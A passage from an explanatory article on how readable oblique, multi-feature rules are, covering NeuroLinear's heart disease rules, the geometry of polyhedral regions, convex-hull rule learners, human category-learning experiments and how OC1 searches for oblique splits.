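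The rules are easier to follow in a different arrangement, which the paper does not give, although the weights are still strange. The two thresholds differ by 36.12, so being a woman has the same effect as adding 36.12 to the score. Both rules can therefore be combined into one oblique condition on eight inputs, given here with rounded numbers. The total starts at 54 and rises by 36 for a woman, 71 for pain that is not angina or 138 for typical angina, 66 for an upward slope, and 100 if no vessels are coloured. It falls by 48 if exercise brings on angina. The patient is negative if blood pressure plus 22 times the ST depression is no higher than this total. For the man above, the total is 191 and his measurements come to about 176, so he is negative.

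### Fewer rules

Setiono and Liu compared NeuroLinear with C4.5rules, a widely used program that derives single-feature rules from a decision tree. They used cross-validation, repeatedly training each method on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. The table shows the averages.

| Data set | Accuracy, C4.5rules | Accuracy, NeuroLinear | Rules, C4.5rules | Rules, NeuroLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
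| Australian credit approval | 84.22% | 83.64% | 14.60 | 6.60 |
| Boston housing | 83.81% | 80.60% | 15.20 | 3.05 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 75.45% | 78.15% | 12.90 | 5.69 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 95.28% | 95.73% | 8.90 | 2.89 |
| Sonar target | 85.61% | 85.39% | 9.70 | 7.03 |

NeuroLinear produced significantly fewer rules on all five data sets. None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the accuracies are equal. On the housing data, NeuroLinear was 3.2 points less accurate, and its results varied so much from one test to the next (a standard deviation of 9 points) that a real difference of this size could easily have gone undetected. The number of rules also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.25 for heart disease, so many of the other rule sets were probably larger than the one in the worked example, which has two rules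 and a default.

In *A comparison between two neural network rule extraction techniques*, Hayashi, Setiono and Yoshida (2000) found that NeuroLinear's rules were slightly more accurate and more concise than those of NeuroRule, which works on measurements that experts have already divided into intervals. They compared the two methods on nine measurements from patients with liver and bile-duct disorders.

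Setiono and Liu expect the smaller rule sets to explain the classification "in a more meaningful and comprehensible way". *A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees* (1999) claims that its small oblique trees keep the "explicitness" of ordinary decision trees. It's reasonable to prefer three rules to fifteen if the rules are otherwise alike, but counting rules treats the seven-input heart score and a condition such as "age ≥ 40" as equally easy to read. The 1997 experiments measured accuracy and the number of rules, and the claim about comprehensibility is an inference from the number of rules.

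### A rule that never fires

Setiono and Liu have a better argument than the rule counts. They fix the yes/no inputs so that only blood pressure and ST depression can vary. The rules for every type of patient then simply compare the same sum, C4 + 21.87·C10, with a threshold that depends on the type. They point out that C4.5's rules do not allow this kind of analysis, because a tree can test any feature at any node.

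They start with a "base case" in which all the relevant yes/no inputs are 0. This is a woman whose chest pain is atypical angina or who has no symptoms, with no angina during exercise, no upward slope and at least one coloured vessel. For her the rules become:

if C4 + 21.87·C10 ≤ 90.07, then negative; otherwise positive.

Setiono and Liu explain that a man with the same values will be diagnosed as positive once the sum exceeds 53.95.

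The paper doesn't compare these thresholds with the ranges of the two features, but its table of features shows that C4 runs from 94 to 200 and C10 from 0 to 6.2. KEEL's *Heart Disease (Cleveland) data set* gives the same ranges. The smallest possible value of the sum is therefore 94 + 21.87·0 = 94, which is above both thresholds, so neither rule can classify a patient within these ranges as negative. To be classified as negative, a woman in the base case would need a blood pressure of 90 or less, which is lower than any in the data, and a man would need one below 54.

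The same thing happens with the rescaled inputs, so a mistake in converting the units can't be the cause. In the base case, the network's weighted sum is −1.35 times the rescaled blood pressure minus 1.73 times the rescaled ST depression. Neither input can be less than 0, so the sum is at most 0, but a negative verdict requires a sum of at least 0.05 for a woman and 0.51 for a man.

The rules still give the same answers as the network, which classifies all these patients as positive, but they are misleading to read. From the two thresholds, a reader could infer that sex matters for this type of patient and that a low enough blood pressure leads to a negative classification. Within the range of the data, neither is true.

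Other cases work as intended. For a man with chest pain that is not angina and the other inputs at 0, the threshold is 124.97. He is negative up to a blood pressure of 124 with no ST depression, but only up to 103 with an ST depression of 1. If he has typical angina instead, the threshold is 192.15.

Setiono and Liu count 24 combinations of the yes/no inputs, but they leave out I22, the input for coloured vessels. Including it doubles the number to 48. By the same arithmetic, 6 of the 48 thresholds are so low that no one in the range of the data is negative, and 3 are so high that everyone is. In the other 39, the slanted line divides patients into two groups. Fixing the yes/no inputs is therefore useful, though the paper's first two examples happen to be cases where the line has no effect.

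The problem would probably have been obvious in a single-feature rule. Anyone who knows that blood pressure in the data starts at 94 can see that "blood pressure ≤ 90.07" is useless. To see the same thing in "C4 + 21.87·C10 ≤ 90.07", a reader has to work out the range of the sum first, and there is little reason to do so when 90.07 looks plausible. This example shows that even people who know a rule well can miss what it implies, though one case can't establish how often that happens.

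Setiono's later work is more cautious. Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2001), in *Neural network rule extraction for credit scoring*, found that NeuroLinear produced concise rules but singled out NeuroRule's rules as easy to understand. Setiono also co-wrote the 2004 survey in which Duch and colleagues warned against "mixing apples with oranges". Setiono, Baesens and Mues (2008), in *Recursive Neural Network Rule Extraction for Data With Mixed Attributes*, kept yes/no and other discrete features in separate conditions from continuous ones. Such a rule can't combine typical angina with a blood pressure of 138 mm Hg in one weighted sum, though it can still add blood pressure to ST depression.

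The credit-scoring chapter in Diederich's collection, which Setiono also co-wrote, questions the use of rule counts to compare different kinds of rules. It notes that four rules may not be as comprehensible as a tree with four leaves, and that comprehensibility also depends on the reader's experience and prior knowledge.

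## What regions do several oblique conditions enclose?

Someone who understands one condition's weighted sum still has to work out where the half-spaces of all the rule's conditions overlap.

### Intersections and unions

Suppose a laboratory calls a pair of measurements, x and y, normal if all three of these conditions hold:

- x − 3y ≤ −2
- 3x − y ≥ 2
- x + y ≤ 10

Neither measurement may exceed 2 less than three times the other, and their total may not exceed 10. Each of these three conditions allows only points on one side of a straight line, including the line itself. The points that meet all three form a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (7, 3) and (3, 7).

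The triangle is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A half-space is convex because a weighted sum changes steadily along a straight line and so stays between its values at the two ends. Any intersection of convex sets is also convex, as Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization*, so every rule that joins oblique conditions with "and" covers a convex region, and if it covers two cases, it also covers their average.

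Joining conditions with "or" gives a union, which is usually not convex. If a lender approves anyone who earns at least 40 or owes at most 5, it approves an applicant who earns 40 and owes 45, and another who earns 10 and owes 5. But it refuses an applicant midway between them, who earns 25 and owes 25. The refused applicants do form a convex region, because each of them fails both conditions, and the complement of a union of half-spaces is always an intersection of the opposite half-spaces. The union itself is convex only if it is a single half-space or the whole space.

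This is why Duch and colleagues should not have called a convex polyhedron a "union" of half-spaces, though the slip doesn't affect their point about comprehensibility. The union of the laboratory's three half-planes is the entire plane. A point outside all three would need x > 3y − 2 and y > 3x − 2, which together imply x + y < 2, but it would also need x + y > 10, so no such point exists. The half-spaces that enclose any polytope likewise cover the whole space together.

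### The triangle and its box

No single condition gives the normal range of x, but the triangle's corners show that x and y each run from 1 to 7. The feature-by-feature summary "x and y are both between 1 and 7" describes a 6×6 square with an area of 36. The triangle has an area of 16, so it fills only 44% of the square. For example, the point (6, 6) is in the square but outside the triangle because its total is too high.

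The summary fails because the normal range of y depends on x. When x is 3, y can be from 1.67 to 7. When x is 5, the range is 2.33 to 5, and when x is 7, y must be 3. A box has the same range of y for every x, so two intervals describe it completely.

With more features, the region can fill a much smaller fraction of the smallest box around it. Suppose the features are the shares of a household's income that go to rent, food and so on. Each share is at least 0, and together they add up to at most 1. Any single share can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the smallest box around the region is the unit cube. With d features, the region fills 1/d! of that cube, which is a half for two features, 1/120 for five and about one part in 3.6 million for ten.

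Replacing each share with the running total up to that point slants the region without changing its volume. The running totals can be any d numbers between 0 and 1 in increasing order. If d numbers are picked at random from that range, they have a 1 in d! chance of being in that order, so the region fills 1/d! of the unit cube. The separate ranges are all correct, but for ten features they barely help the reader identify which households belong to the region. The original description, "the shares are not negative and add up to at most 1", is easy to understand, even though it includes an oblique condition on all ten features.

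### Conditions that change nothing

Axis-parallel conditions on the same feature can be merged. If a path through a decision tree requires age ≥ 25, then age ≤ 60, then age ≥ 30, a reader can combine the three into "age from 30 to 60". However long the path is, at most one interval per feature remains, so a box over d features has at most 2d faces (the flat pieces of its boundary).

Oblique conditions rarely merge like this, because each can have its own slant. Twenty of them can enclose a region with twenty faces, even with only two features. A condition can also be redundant, which means that removing it leaves the region unchanged. Suppose the laboratory adds a fourth condition, x − y ≤ 6. It looks as plausible as the others, but adding the first condition to the third gives 2x − 2y ≤ 8, so x − y already cannot exceed 4. This proof is short, but a reader has to know which conditions to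 add, and with seven features and a dozen conditions, finding the right combination by hand would take a lot of luck.

Whether a condition is redundant also depends on the other conditions. If the laboratory later relaxes the limit on the total from 10 to 20, the point (14, 6) satisfies the first three conditions but not the fourth. Changing one number can therefore make a previously redundant condition exclude points.

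Linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear conditions, can show whether a condition is redundant. Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák explain in *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection* (2014) that testing a condition takes one linear program. The program leaves that condition out and finds the most extreme value the condition's weighted sum can reach under the others. For x − y, the highest value is 4, which is below 6, so the condition is redundant.

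Testing every condition takes one linear program per condition. Clarkson's method, the fastest in practice, keeps these programs small. According to *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022), it compares each condition only with a list of those already found to be necessary. Each test either proves the condition redundant or adds another necessary one to the list. If only ten of 200 conditions are necessary, each program compares a condition with at most about ten others. Fukuda and colleagues assume that the region has some thickness in every direction, because in a flat region, removing one redundant condition can make another necessary.

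Redundant conditions are also easier to find when the conditions are sparse. *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality* (2016) gives a method for conditions with at most two features each. The number of steps it needs depends only on the number of conditions and features, not on how many digits the weights have.

Computers solve linear programs of this size almost instantly, so a program that learns oblique rules could delete redundant conditions before anyone reads them. The same kind of calculation would have detected the heart disease rule that never fires. A reader would still have to work out what region the remaining conditions enclose.

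### Counting the regions

A model with several rules divides the feature space into many regions, according to which conditions hold. The number of regions is largest when the hyperplanes are in general position. For lines, this means no two are parallel and no three meet at a point.

In *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, Stanley (2006) counts the regions by adding one line at a time. A new line creates one region each time it crosses an old line and one more at the end, so n lines make 1 + n + C(n, 2) regions. The triangle's three lines make seven regions. The redundant fourth line raises the number to 11, but all four new regions are outside the triangle.

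The argument also works with more features. The old hyperplanes cut a new hyperplane into pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. If r(n, d) is the number of regions for n hyperplanes and d features, then

r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1),

and it follows that

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

| Hyperplanes | 2 features | 3 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
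| 5 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
| 10 | 56 | 176 | 638 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 21,700 |

Twenty oblique conditions fit on one page. If each condition is a separate rule with its own weight, and the model sums the weights of the rules that apply, it can produce 21,700 different outputs with only five features. An oblique decision tree with twenty nodes has only 21 leaves, because each test divides only the cases that reach it. Neural networks can divide the space into far more regions, as a later section explains.

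Twenty axis-parallel conditions on five features make at most 3,125 regions, when each feature has four thresholds. That is also a large number, but these regions are much easier to identify because each feature has five bands, and a reader can describe any region by listing its bands, such as "second income band, fourth debt band" and so on. The 21,700 regions made by oblique conditions have no such names. Each can be identified by a list of twenty yes/no answers, but most of the more than one million possible lists describe no region.

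The typical oblique region doesn't have many more faces than the typical box. With twenty hyperplanes and five features, the other 19 cut each hyperplane into 5,036 pieces, and each piece is a face of two regions. The average region therefore has 9.3 faces, compared with 8 for the 3,125 boxes. More than half of the twenty conditions are redundant for an average region, although which ones are redundant varies by region. Some regions have a face on every hyperplane. *Rich Cells in an Arrangement of Hyperplanes* calls these "rich" and proves that for three or more features there are at most about C(n, d − 2) of them when n is large, a small share of the total. A reader's main difficulty is usually finding out which conditions matter, and then imagining nine slanted faces in five dimensions.

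### Faces or corners

A list of conditions describes a polytope by its faces. A list of corners can describe it too, since a polytope consists of all the weighted averages of its corners. For the triangle, the two lists are equally long, with three faces and three corners, but for some other shapes one list is longer than the other.

| Region | Faces | Corners | Faces, 10 features | Corners, 10 features |
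|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2d | 2^d | 20 | 1,024 |
| Non-negative shares that add up to at most 1 | d + 1 | d + 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Distances from zero that add up to at most 1 | 2^d | 2d | 1,024 | 20 |

The last region contains the cases whose measurements, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1. Describing it with oblique conditions takes one condition for each combination of signs, or 1,024 for ten features. Listing its corners is much simpler, because each has one measurement equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0, and the one-sentence definition is simpler still. A region can therefore have over a thousand slanted faces and still be easy to understand, if someone finds the right description.

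The list of conditions and the list of corners suit different tasks. The conditions are better for checking whether a case belongs to the region, because a single failed condition rules it out. With the corners, the reader would have to find a weighted average of them that equals the case. For example, the point (4, 4) is in the triangle because it is a quarter of (1, 1) plus three eighths each of (7, 3) and (3, 7), but those weights are hard to find by inspection.

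Corners are better for finding extremes. A weighted sum over a polytope always reaches its highest value at a corner. At the triangle's corners, x − y is 0, 4 and −4, so the condition x − y ≤ 6 is redundant. Corners can also serve as examples, because each is a possible case that an expert can judge. But they are extreme cases, and with many features there may be no real person near them.

A list of corners can't describe an unbounded region. The region defined by the lender's policy, income − 2·debt ≥ 10, has one face and no corners. Enclosing a bounded region with d features takes at least d + 1 conditions, so a rule with fewer conditions always leaves the region open in some direction.

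### Classes that need several polyhedra

A single rule can describe a class exactly only if the class is convex. *PLUME* (2019) considers the favourable case, in which all the examples of one class lie in a single convex region and the other class surrounds them. One polyhedron then encloses the inner class. The outer class isn't convex, but it doesn't need rules because it can be the default class.

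Many classes are not convex. Patients with body temperatures of 34 °C and 40 °C are both ill, but the average of the two temperatures is a healthy 37 °C. No single rule can cover both patients without also covering healthy people. "Ill" therefore needs at least two rules, unless it is the default and a single rule describes "healthy". If neither class is convex, as in a chequerboard pattern, at least one of them needs several polyhedra. A decision tree produces these because each leaf covers one polyhedron and a class is the union of its leaves.

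Researchers also use polyhedra to describe groups that a program has found in unlabelled data. *Interpretable Clustering via Multi-Polytope Machines* (2021) looks for the groups and their polytopes together. In *Cluster Explanation via Polyhedral Descriptions* (2022), each condition involves only a few features and has small whole-number weights. These limits make the conditions easier to read, but sometimes no set of allowed conditions can separate even groups that don't overlap. The method lets polyhedra overlap but adds a penalty when data points fall into more than one. In the experiments, many polyhedra overlapped, but few data points lay in the overlaps.

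The 2022 paper's complexity score adds one to the number of features in each condition and sums the results. The laboratory's triangle scores 9. The square around it scores 8, only one point lower, although it is much easier to picture. Adding the redundant fourth condition would raise the triangle's score to 12. Finding the description with the lowest score is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

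### One hull per class

A program can enclose the cases of each class in a shape and take the conditions from its faces, instead of choosing conditions one at a time. Newlands and Webb (1995), in *Polygonal Inductive Generalisation System*, first tried this with two features and polygons that did not have to be convex. Each polygon grew to include nearby cases of its class, as long as it did not include any case of another class.

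They compared it with C4.5, a program that learns single-feature trees, and with OC1, Murthy and colleagues' program for oblique trees. The test data came from six drawn patterns, each with 1,600 training cases. The polygons were the most accurate on curved shapes, though on the circle they led by at most about one percentage point. On a pattern of parallel slanted stripes, they reached 98.2% accuracy, against 99.2% for OC1 and 94.4% for C4.5. Each class typically needed two to five polygons. About 6% of cases fell outside every polygon, and the program assigned these to the nearest one.

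Newlands and Webb (2003), in *Convex Hulls as an Hypothesis Language Bias*, extended the idea to any number of features with a program called CH1. Each rule is a convex hull around cases of one class, plus a list of allowed values for any categorical features. CH1 starts with a default rule for the most common class and adds new rules in front of the old ones, so each new rule acts as an exception to the earlier ones. It stops when no misclassified cases remain or a new rule fails to reduce their number.

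They tested CH1 and C4.5 on 22 public datasets, with 100 random splits into training and test data for each. These are some of the averages:

| Data | Classes | Hulls, CH1 | Boxes, C4.5 | Accuracy, CH1 | Accuracy, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 3 | 5.6 | 108.2 | 83.26% | 76.67% |
| Ionosphere | 2 | 5.0 | 29.4 | 90.83% | 87.71% |
| Iris | 3 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 69.85% | 94.74% |
| Image segments | 7 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 91.94% | 94.41% |
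| Sonar | 2 | 2.5 | 31.6 | 56.64% | 74.12% |
| Hepatitis | 2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 40.51% | 41.57% |

Over all 22 datasets, CH1 averaged 6 hulls and C4.5 averaged 39 boxes. Newlands and Webb describe the difference as about an order of magnitude, which slightly overstates the ratio of 6.5. CH1 was more accurate than C4.5 on three datasets and less accurate on 19, and its average accuracy was 69.7%, against 81.2% for C4.5.

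Newlands and Webb argue that convex hulls suit these data because the number of hulls is close to the number of classes. This is weak evidence, since a method that starts by enclosing whole classes will naturally produce about one hull per class. On the hepatitis data, the method produced two hulls for two classes, but most of its predictions were still wrong.

They suspect that approximations in the hull software, which had trouble with five or more features, hurt the accuracy. They also suggest that public datasets may suit programs that use boxes. Another likely cause is that a hull fits its training cases too tightly. If a new case resembles the training cases, the chance that it falls outside their hull roughly equals the share of cases that are corners of the hull. With many features and few cases, nearly every case is a corner, so most new cases fall outside. A box around the same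 training cases is larger and contains more of the new ones.

The comparison also counts a hull as one region however many faces it has, and the paper doesn't report the number of faces. It does quote Klee's formula for the worst case, which gives a hull with 100 corners up to 9,312 faces with five features and about 61 million with ten. Randomly scattered cases give far fewer faces, but each face is still an oblique condition that can involve every numeric feature.

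Newlands and Webb share the concern that a reader can follow each of many small boxes without seeing the whole class, but they admit that the structure of a hull is "not directly comprehensible" either. They hope that computational geometry could later be used to extract simpler descriptions of the hulls, such as their diameters, but they do not demonstrate this.

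## Do people find rules over combined features harder to use?

Neither Gudys and Sikora nor Setiono and Liu tested their oblique rules on readers. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people problem-solving tasks with four kinds of model: decision tables (grids that show the outcome for each combination of conditions), binary decision trees, single-feature rules and oblique rules. They measured how accurate people's answers were, how long people took and how confident they felt.

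People did significantly better with decision tables on all three measures, and in a vote afterwards they clearly preferred tables for ease of use. This suggests that oblique rules are harder to use than tables. The abstract does not rank the other three formats, so it is unclear whether oblique rules are also harder to use than trees or single-feature rules.

Weighted sums can't be the only reason tables did best, because tables also beat trees and single-feature rules. The lender's two-part policy, "approve if income ≥ 40 and debt ≤ 15", can be written as a table with four entries, a tree with three leaves or one rule with a default. All three contain the same information, so any difference in how well people use them comes from the layout. Layout may also explain some of the difference when people do worse with an oblique rule than with a table.

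### Rule length

Many learning programs use size to measure comprehensibility, counting the leaves of a tree, the "and"s in a rule set or the connections in a neural network. In *Comprehensibility of classification trees*, Piltaver and colleagues cite user studies as evidence that size alone is too simple a measure. For *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), they put 98 questions to 69 people to find out which properties of a tree matter. They looked at how response times changed with the tree's structure for several kinds of task, such as classifying a case or explaining a classification. The results supported two new measures that they proposed.

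Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer shorter rules by collecting nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules that a program had learned in four subject areas. They found no evidence of this preference, and in two of the areas people somewhat preferred longer rules.

This study measured plausibility, meaning how readily people accept a rule as an explanation for a prediction, not how many mistakes they make when applying it. A long rule may convince people because it contains more reasons, even if it takes longer to check. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their results to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. If this fallacy explains the results, people preferred some of the longer rules because of a reasoning mistake, and their preference is little evidence of how well they could use those rules.

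They also describe a study in which Pazzani and colleagues found that experts were more willing to accept rules that respect monotonicity, such as rules in which more debt never helps an applicant. Monotonicity is easier to check in an oblique condition than in a large tree, because the expert only has to look at the signs of the weights instead of comparing many paths. In Setiono and Liu's heart disease rule, an expert doing this would soon notice the odd sign on typical angina.

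### Learning a slanted boundary from examples

Psychologists have studied a related question in more detail: how well people learn an oblique boundary when nobody tells them the rule. In a typical experiment, participants see hundreds of patterns one at a time, such as striped circles that differ in the width and tilt of their stripes. They assign each pattern to category A or B and then find out whether they were right.

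In the single-feature task, only one feature matters, so the boundary is at a right angle to that feature's axis. In the diagonal task, both features matter, so the boundary is slanted. Psychologists call these categories "rule-based" and "information-integration", respectively. According to *Categorization* (2016), a review of experiments with people and animals, the diagonal task is essentially the single-feature task turned by 45 degrees. The categories are equally compact and equally far apart in both tasks, so a difference in performance can't come from their spacing.

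People learn the single-feature task more easily than the diagonal task, reach higher accuracy, and can say what rule they used. They often improve suddenly. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* aligns participants' results at the point where each first got about five out of six answers right. Accuracy jumped there and stayed high, as one would expect if they had just found the rule. In the diagonal task, according to the review, people gradually associate whole patterns with responses and can't put what they know into words.

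*Implicit and Explicit Category Learning by Macaques (Macaca mulatta) and Humans* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2010) compared the two species on these tasks. The macaques also found the single-feature task easier. The review reports that in the first 600 trials of their second task, they got 90% right if it was the single-feature task and 67% if it was the diagonal one. Eight pigeons learned each task, and the two groups learned equally fast and reached the same accuracy.

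The pigeons' results suggest that a diagonal boundary is harder only for a learner that can attend to one feature at a time. People have trouble separating a colour's brightness from its saturation, and according to the review, rotating a boundary over such features would make no difference to them. Whether a boundary is oblique for a person therefore depends on the features that person perceives, which may differ from those in the dataset.

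In *Generalization of Category Knowledge and Dimensional Categorization in Humans*, Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues trained people and macaques on patterns from one part of the range and then tested them on the rest. The review describes people's transfer as flawless on the single-feature task and faltering on the diagonal one. In a later experiment, people got feedback only after each block of trials. Those who had learned the single-feature task still applied their rule to new patterns, but those who had learned the diagonal task couldn't transfer their knowledge at all.

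The geometry may explain part of this. In the diagonal task, the threshold on each feature depends on the other feature, so it changes in the new region, while the threshold in the single-feature task stays the same. A person who had learned only "wide stripes are usually B" would use the wrong width cutoff there. Someone with a written formula would not have this problem, since the same weights apply everywhere.

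Even when only one feature matters, people may sort poorly. In *The impact of category separation on unsupervised categorization*, Ell and Ashby (2011) asked people to sort patterns into two groups without feedback. Earlier studies had found good performance when one feature separated the groups. Ell and Ashby kept the groups just as far apart but let the relevant feature vary more within each group. Their participants performed poorly, and many didn't identify the relevant feature.

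### One learning system or two

One explanation for the difference between the tasks is that people have two ways of learning categories. In an influential model called COVIS, an explicit system tests rules that people can put into words, and an implicit system links patterns to responses. The implicit system needs immediate feedback, because the brain's record of the pattern and the response soon fades. The explicit system can keep both in working memory until feedback arrives.

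Smith and colleagues tested this by giving some participants feedback after every trial and others only after every six trials. Deferred feedback made people worse at the diagonal task but had no effect on the single-feature task, as COVIS predicts. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky objected that the diagonal task also requires attention to two features, and may simply be harder. They added an "and" task, in which short, upright lines belonged to one category and all other lines to the other. People can put this rule into words, but it uses two features. Deferred feedback hurt performance on the "and" task as much as on the diagonal task, which suggests that a single learning system could explain the results.

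Smith and colleagues had shown rectangles of green dots that differed in size and density, whereas Le Pelley and colleagues had shown single lines that differed in length and tilt. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues therefore repeated both experiments and then ran the "and" task with dots (*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, 2025). Each participant completed 600 trials, and the table shows average accuracy in the last 100.

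| Patterns | Task | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Single feature | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | Diagonal | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | "And" | 82% | 74% |
| Dots, first test | "And" | 76% | 72% |
| Dots, first test | Diagonal | 84% | 70% |
| Dots, second test | "And" | 75% | 72% |
| Dots, second test | Diagonal | 82% | 70% |

These averages leave out everyone who scored below 60% in the last 100 trials. Across all the experiments, including one with lines that is not in the table, this removed 29 of the 89 people who did the diagonal task with deferred feedback and 6 of the 85 who did it with immediate feedback. The table therefore probably understates how much deferring feedback hurt performance on the diagonal task.

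With lines, deferred feedback hurt performance on the "and" task and the diagonal task about equally, as Le Pelley and colleagues had found. With dots, it hurt performance on the diagonal task much more. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that neither side can easily explain both results. COVIS does not explain why the type of pattern should matter. The critics could reply that the features of the dot patterns are hard to tell apart, so people may have used just one feature in the "and" task. But then they would probably have done the same in the diagonal task.

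The results with immediate feedback matter more for readability than the dispute does. With dots, people learned the diagonal task almost as well as the single-feature task, and Edmunds and colleagues found no significant difference. People also did better on the diagonal task than on the "and" task, by 8 points in one experiment and 7 in the other. Edmunds and colleagues didn't test this gap separately, but it is about three times its standard error in each experiment, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A slanted boundary can evidently be easier to learn than two axis-parallel conditions joined by "and".

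The formulas that Edmunds and colleagues used to draw the dots suggest a possible reason. In the experiments that compared the diagonal task with the "and" task, each diagonal category had two typical kinds of pattern, with about 900 and 975 green pixels in one category and about 1,840 and 2,090 in the other. Someone who judged only how much green was on the screen could therefore do nearly as well as someone who used the exact diagonal. Le Pelley and colleagues had already worried that people might see the two features of the dot patterns as one. Like body-mass index, the amount of green combines two measurements into something a person can recognise.

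A simple rule about the amount of green can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment that compared the diagonal task with the single-feature task, one category was small and dense and the other was large and sparse, so both contained about the same amount of green, yet people still got 82% right. Deferred feedback also did more harm in the diagonal task than when only the size of the rectangle mattered, which we wouldn't expect if people had used such a rule.

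### Falling back on one feature

A learner can do fairly well on a diagonal task with a single-feature rule. In the experiment with small, dense rectangles and large, sparse ones, the best threshold on size alone classifies about 77% correctly. In the two later experiments with dots, the best single-feature rule gets about 75% right. With immediate feedback, average accuracy was 82% to 84%, so at least some people must have used both features. With deferred feedback, it was 70% or 71%, about what we would expect if people used one feature and made some mistakes.

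Other experiments suggest the same. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* draws on experiments in which people waited a shorter or longer time for feedback on each striped pattern. With long delays, fewer people appeared to use a diagonal strategy, and many of the others seemed to follow a simple rule rather than guess.

Researchers usually infer these strategies from the pattern of answers. As *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* explains, they fit a vertical or horizontal line and a slanted line to each person's responses and see which separates them better. Edmunds and colleagues avoided this method because recent research has found that it often misidentifies people's strategies. Comparing average accuracy with that of the best single-feature rule avoids the problem, but it can't show what any individual did.

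These learners are in much the same position as a loan officer who sees the lender's decisions but not its formula. After a few hundred cases, the officer might conclude that the lender requires an income of at least 40. That rule would be right for many applicants, so the officer might have little reason to notice that the required income rises with debt.

### Learning a boundary and reading a formula

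Someone who reads "approve if income − 2·debt ≥ 10" is given the rule but has to calculate the score. Participants in the category-learning experiments had to learn from feedback which features mattered, and they judged sizes and angles by eye without calculating. The boundary was usually slanted at 45 degrees, so both features counted about equally. The experiments therefore can't show how people cope with weights such as 0.93 and −1.87, or with a score that adds years to money.

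A category can be hard to learn even when its rule is easy to read. *Social incentives improve deliberative but not procedural learning in older adults* describes an information-integration task in which each pattern has four features with two possible values each. One feature is irrelevant. The other three each count as 1 or −1, and the pattern belongs to category A if their sum is above zero. The task is awkward to learn because there are 16 different patterns, and a person who uses only one relevant feature still gets 75% right, which could tempt them to stop looking. But the rule can be written simply as "A if at least two of these three features have the right value", which is the same kind of rule as "at least 5 of 10".

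People's difficulty with diagonal tasks suggests that, without the formula, they would have trouble working out an oblique boundary from individual decisions or explaining it to someone else. It doesn't show that they would struggle with a written oblique rule. The results with dots also support the idea that a combination is easier to use when it corresponds to something people already recognise.

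Asking people to classify cases is not enough to test how well they read oblique rules, because with a calculator most people could work out a weighted sum correctly without understanding it. Xuan, Small and colleagues studied a broader kind of understanding in an online study with 200 participants, asking whether people can pick out the facts an explanation provides and recognise what information it lacks.

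The heart disease rule that never fires would make a good test of this kind. Researchers could show participants the rule and the range of each feature, then ask how low a patient's blood pressure must be for a negative result. Many would probably work out the threshold correctly without noticing that no patient in the data has blood pressure that low.

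## How are oblique conditions learned, and can they be kept readable?

Like the people in the dot experiments, a program that learns oblique conditions has to find a slanted boundary from examples. At each node of a decision tree, it looks for the condition that best separates the classes among the training cases that reach that node. A program can try every single-feature condition, but there are usually far too many oblique conditions to try. The shortcuts that programs take instead tend to produce long sums that involve every feature.

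### Counting the possible splits

For a learning program, two conditions are equivalent if they divide the training cases the same way. With n cases, each feature has about n distinct thresholds, so d features allow about n·d axis-parallel splits. For 100 applicants described by income and debt, that is about 200 splits.

Murthy and colleagues count the oblique splits as follows. Any d cases determine a hyperplane that passes through them, just as two points determine a line. Tilting this hyperplane slightly puts each of the d cases on one side or the other, which can happen in 2^d ways. There are C(n, d) ways to choose the d cases, so the number of splits is at most

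2^d · C(n, d).

For the 100 applicants, the formula gives 19,800 splits. This is only an upper limit, because different pairs of applicants can lead to the same split. If no three applicants lie on one line, the true number is 4,950, which a computer can check quickly. But the count grows roughly like n^d. The breast cancer data, with 683 cases and nine features, allow 6,147 axis-parallel splits and up to about 4 × 10²² oblique ones.

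Heath proved in 1992 that finding the hyperplane with the fewest misclassified cases is NP-hard, so probably no fast method will always find it. Linear programming can easily find the hyperplane that minimises the total distance by which cases fall on the wrong side. However, people usually judge a classifier by how many cases it gets right, regardless of how narrowly it misses the others.

### How OC1 searches

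OC1 makes the search manageable by adjusting one number at a time. Suppose its current condition is income − a·debt ≥ 10, and four applicants reach the node:

| Income | Debt | Lender's decision | Passes the condition if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | Approved | a ≤ 4 |
| 100 | 40 | Approved | a ≤ 2.25 |
| 35 | 15 | Refused | a ≤ 1.67 |
| 20 | 10 | Refused | a ≤ 1 |

Any value of a above 1.67 and up to 2.25 separates the approved applicants from the refused ones. OC1 sorts the four limits, tries the midpoint of each gap between them and chooses 1.96, which classifies every applicant correctly. The lender's actual weight of 2 would work equally well, but OC1 doesn't favor round numbers.

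The full procedure at a node has five steps:

1. Find the best axis-parallel split and start from there.
2. Adjust the weights and the threshold in turn, as in the example. Keep a change if it lowers the impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are on each side. Continue until no single change helps.
3. Pick a random direction and change all the numbers at once, by whatever amount works best. If this helps, go back to step 2. Give up after five failed attempts.
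4. Start again from a random hyperplane, for 20 starts in total.
5. Use the best oblique split found, unless the best axis-parallel split is at least as good.

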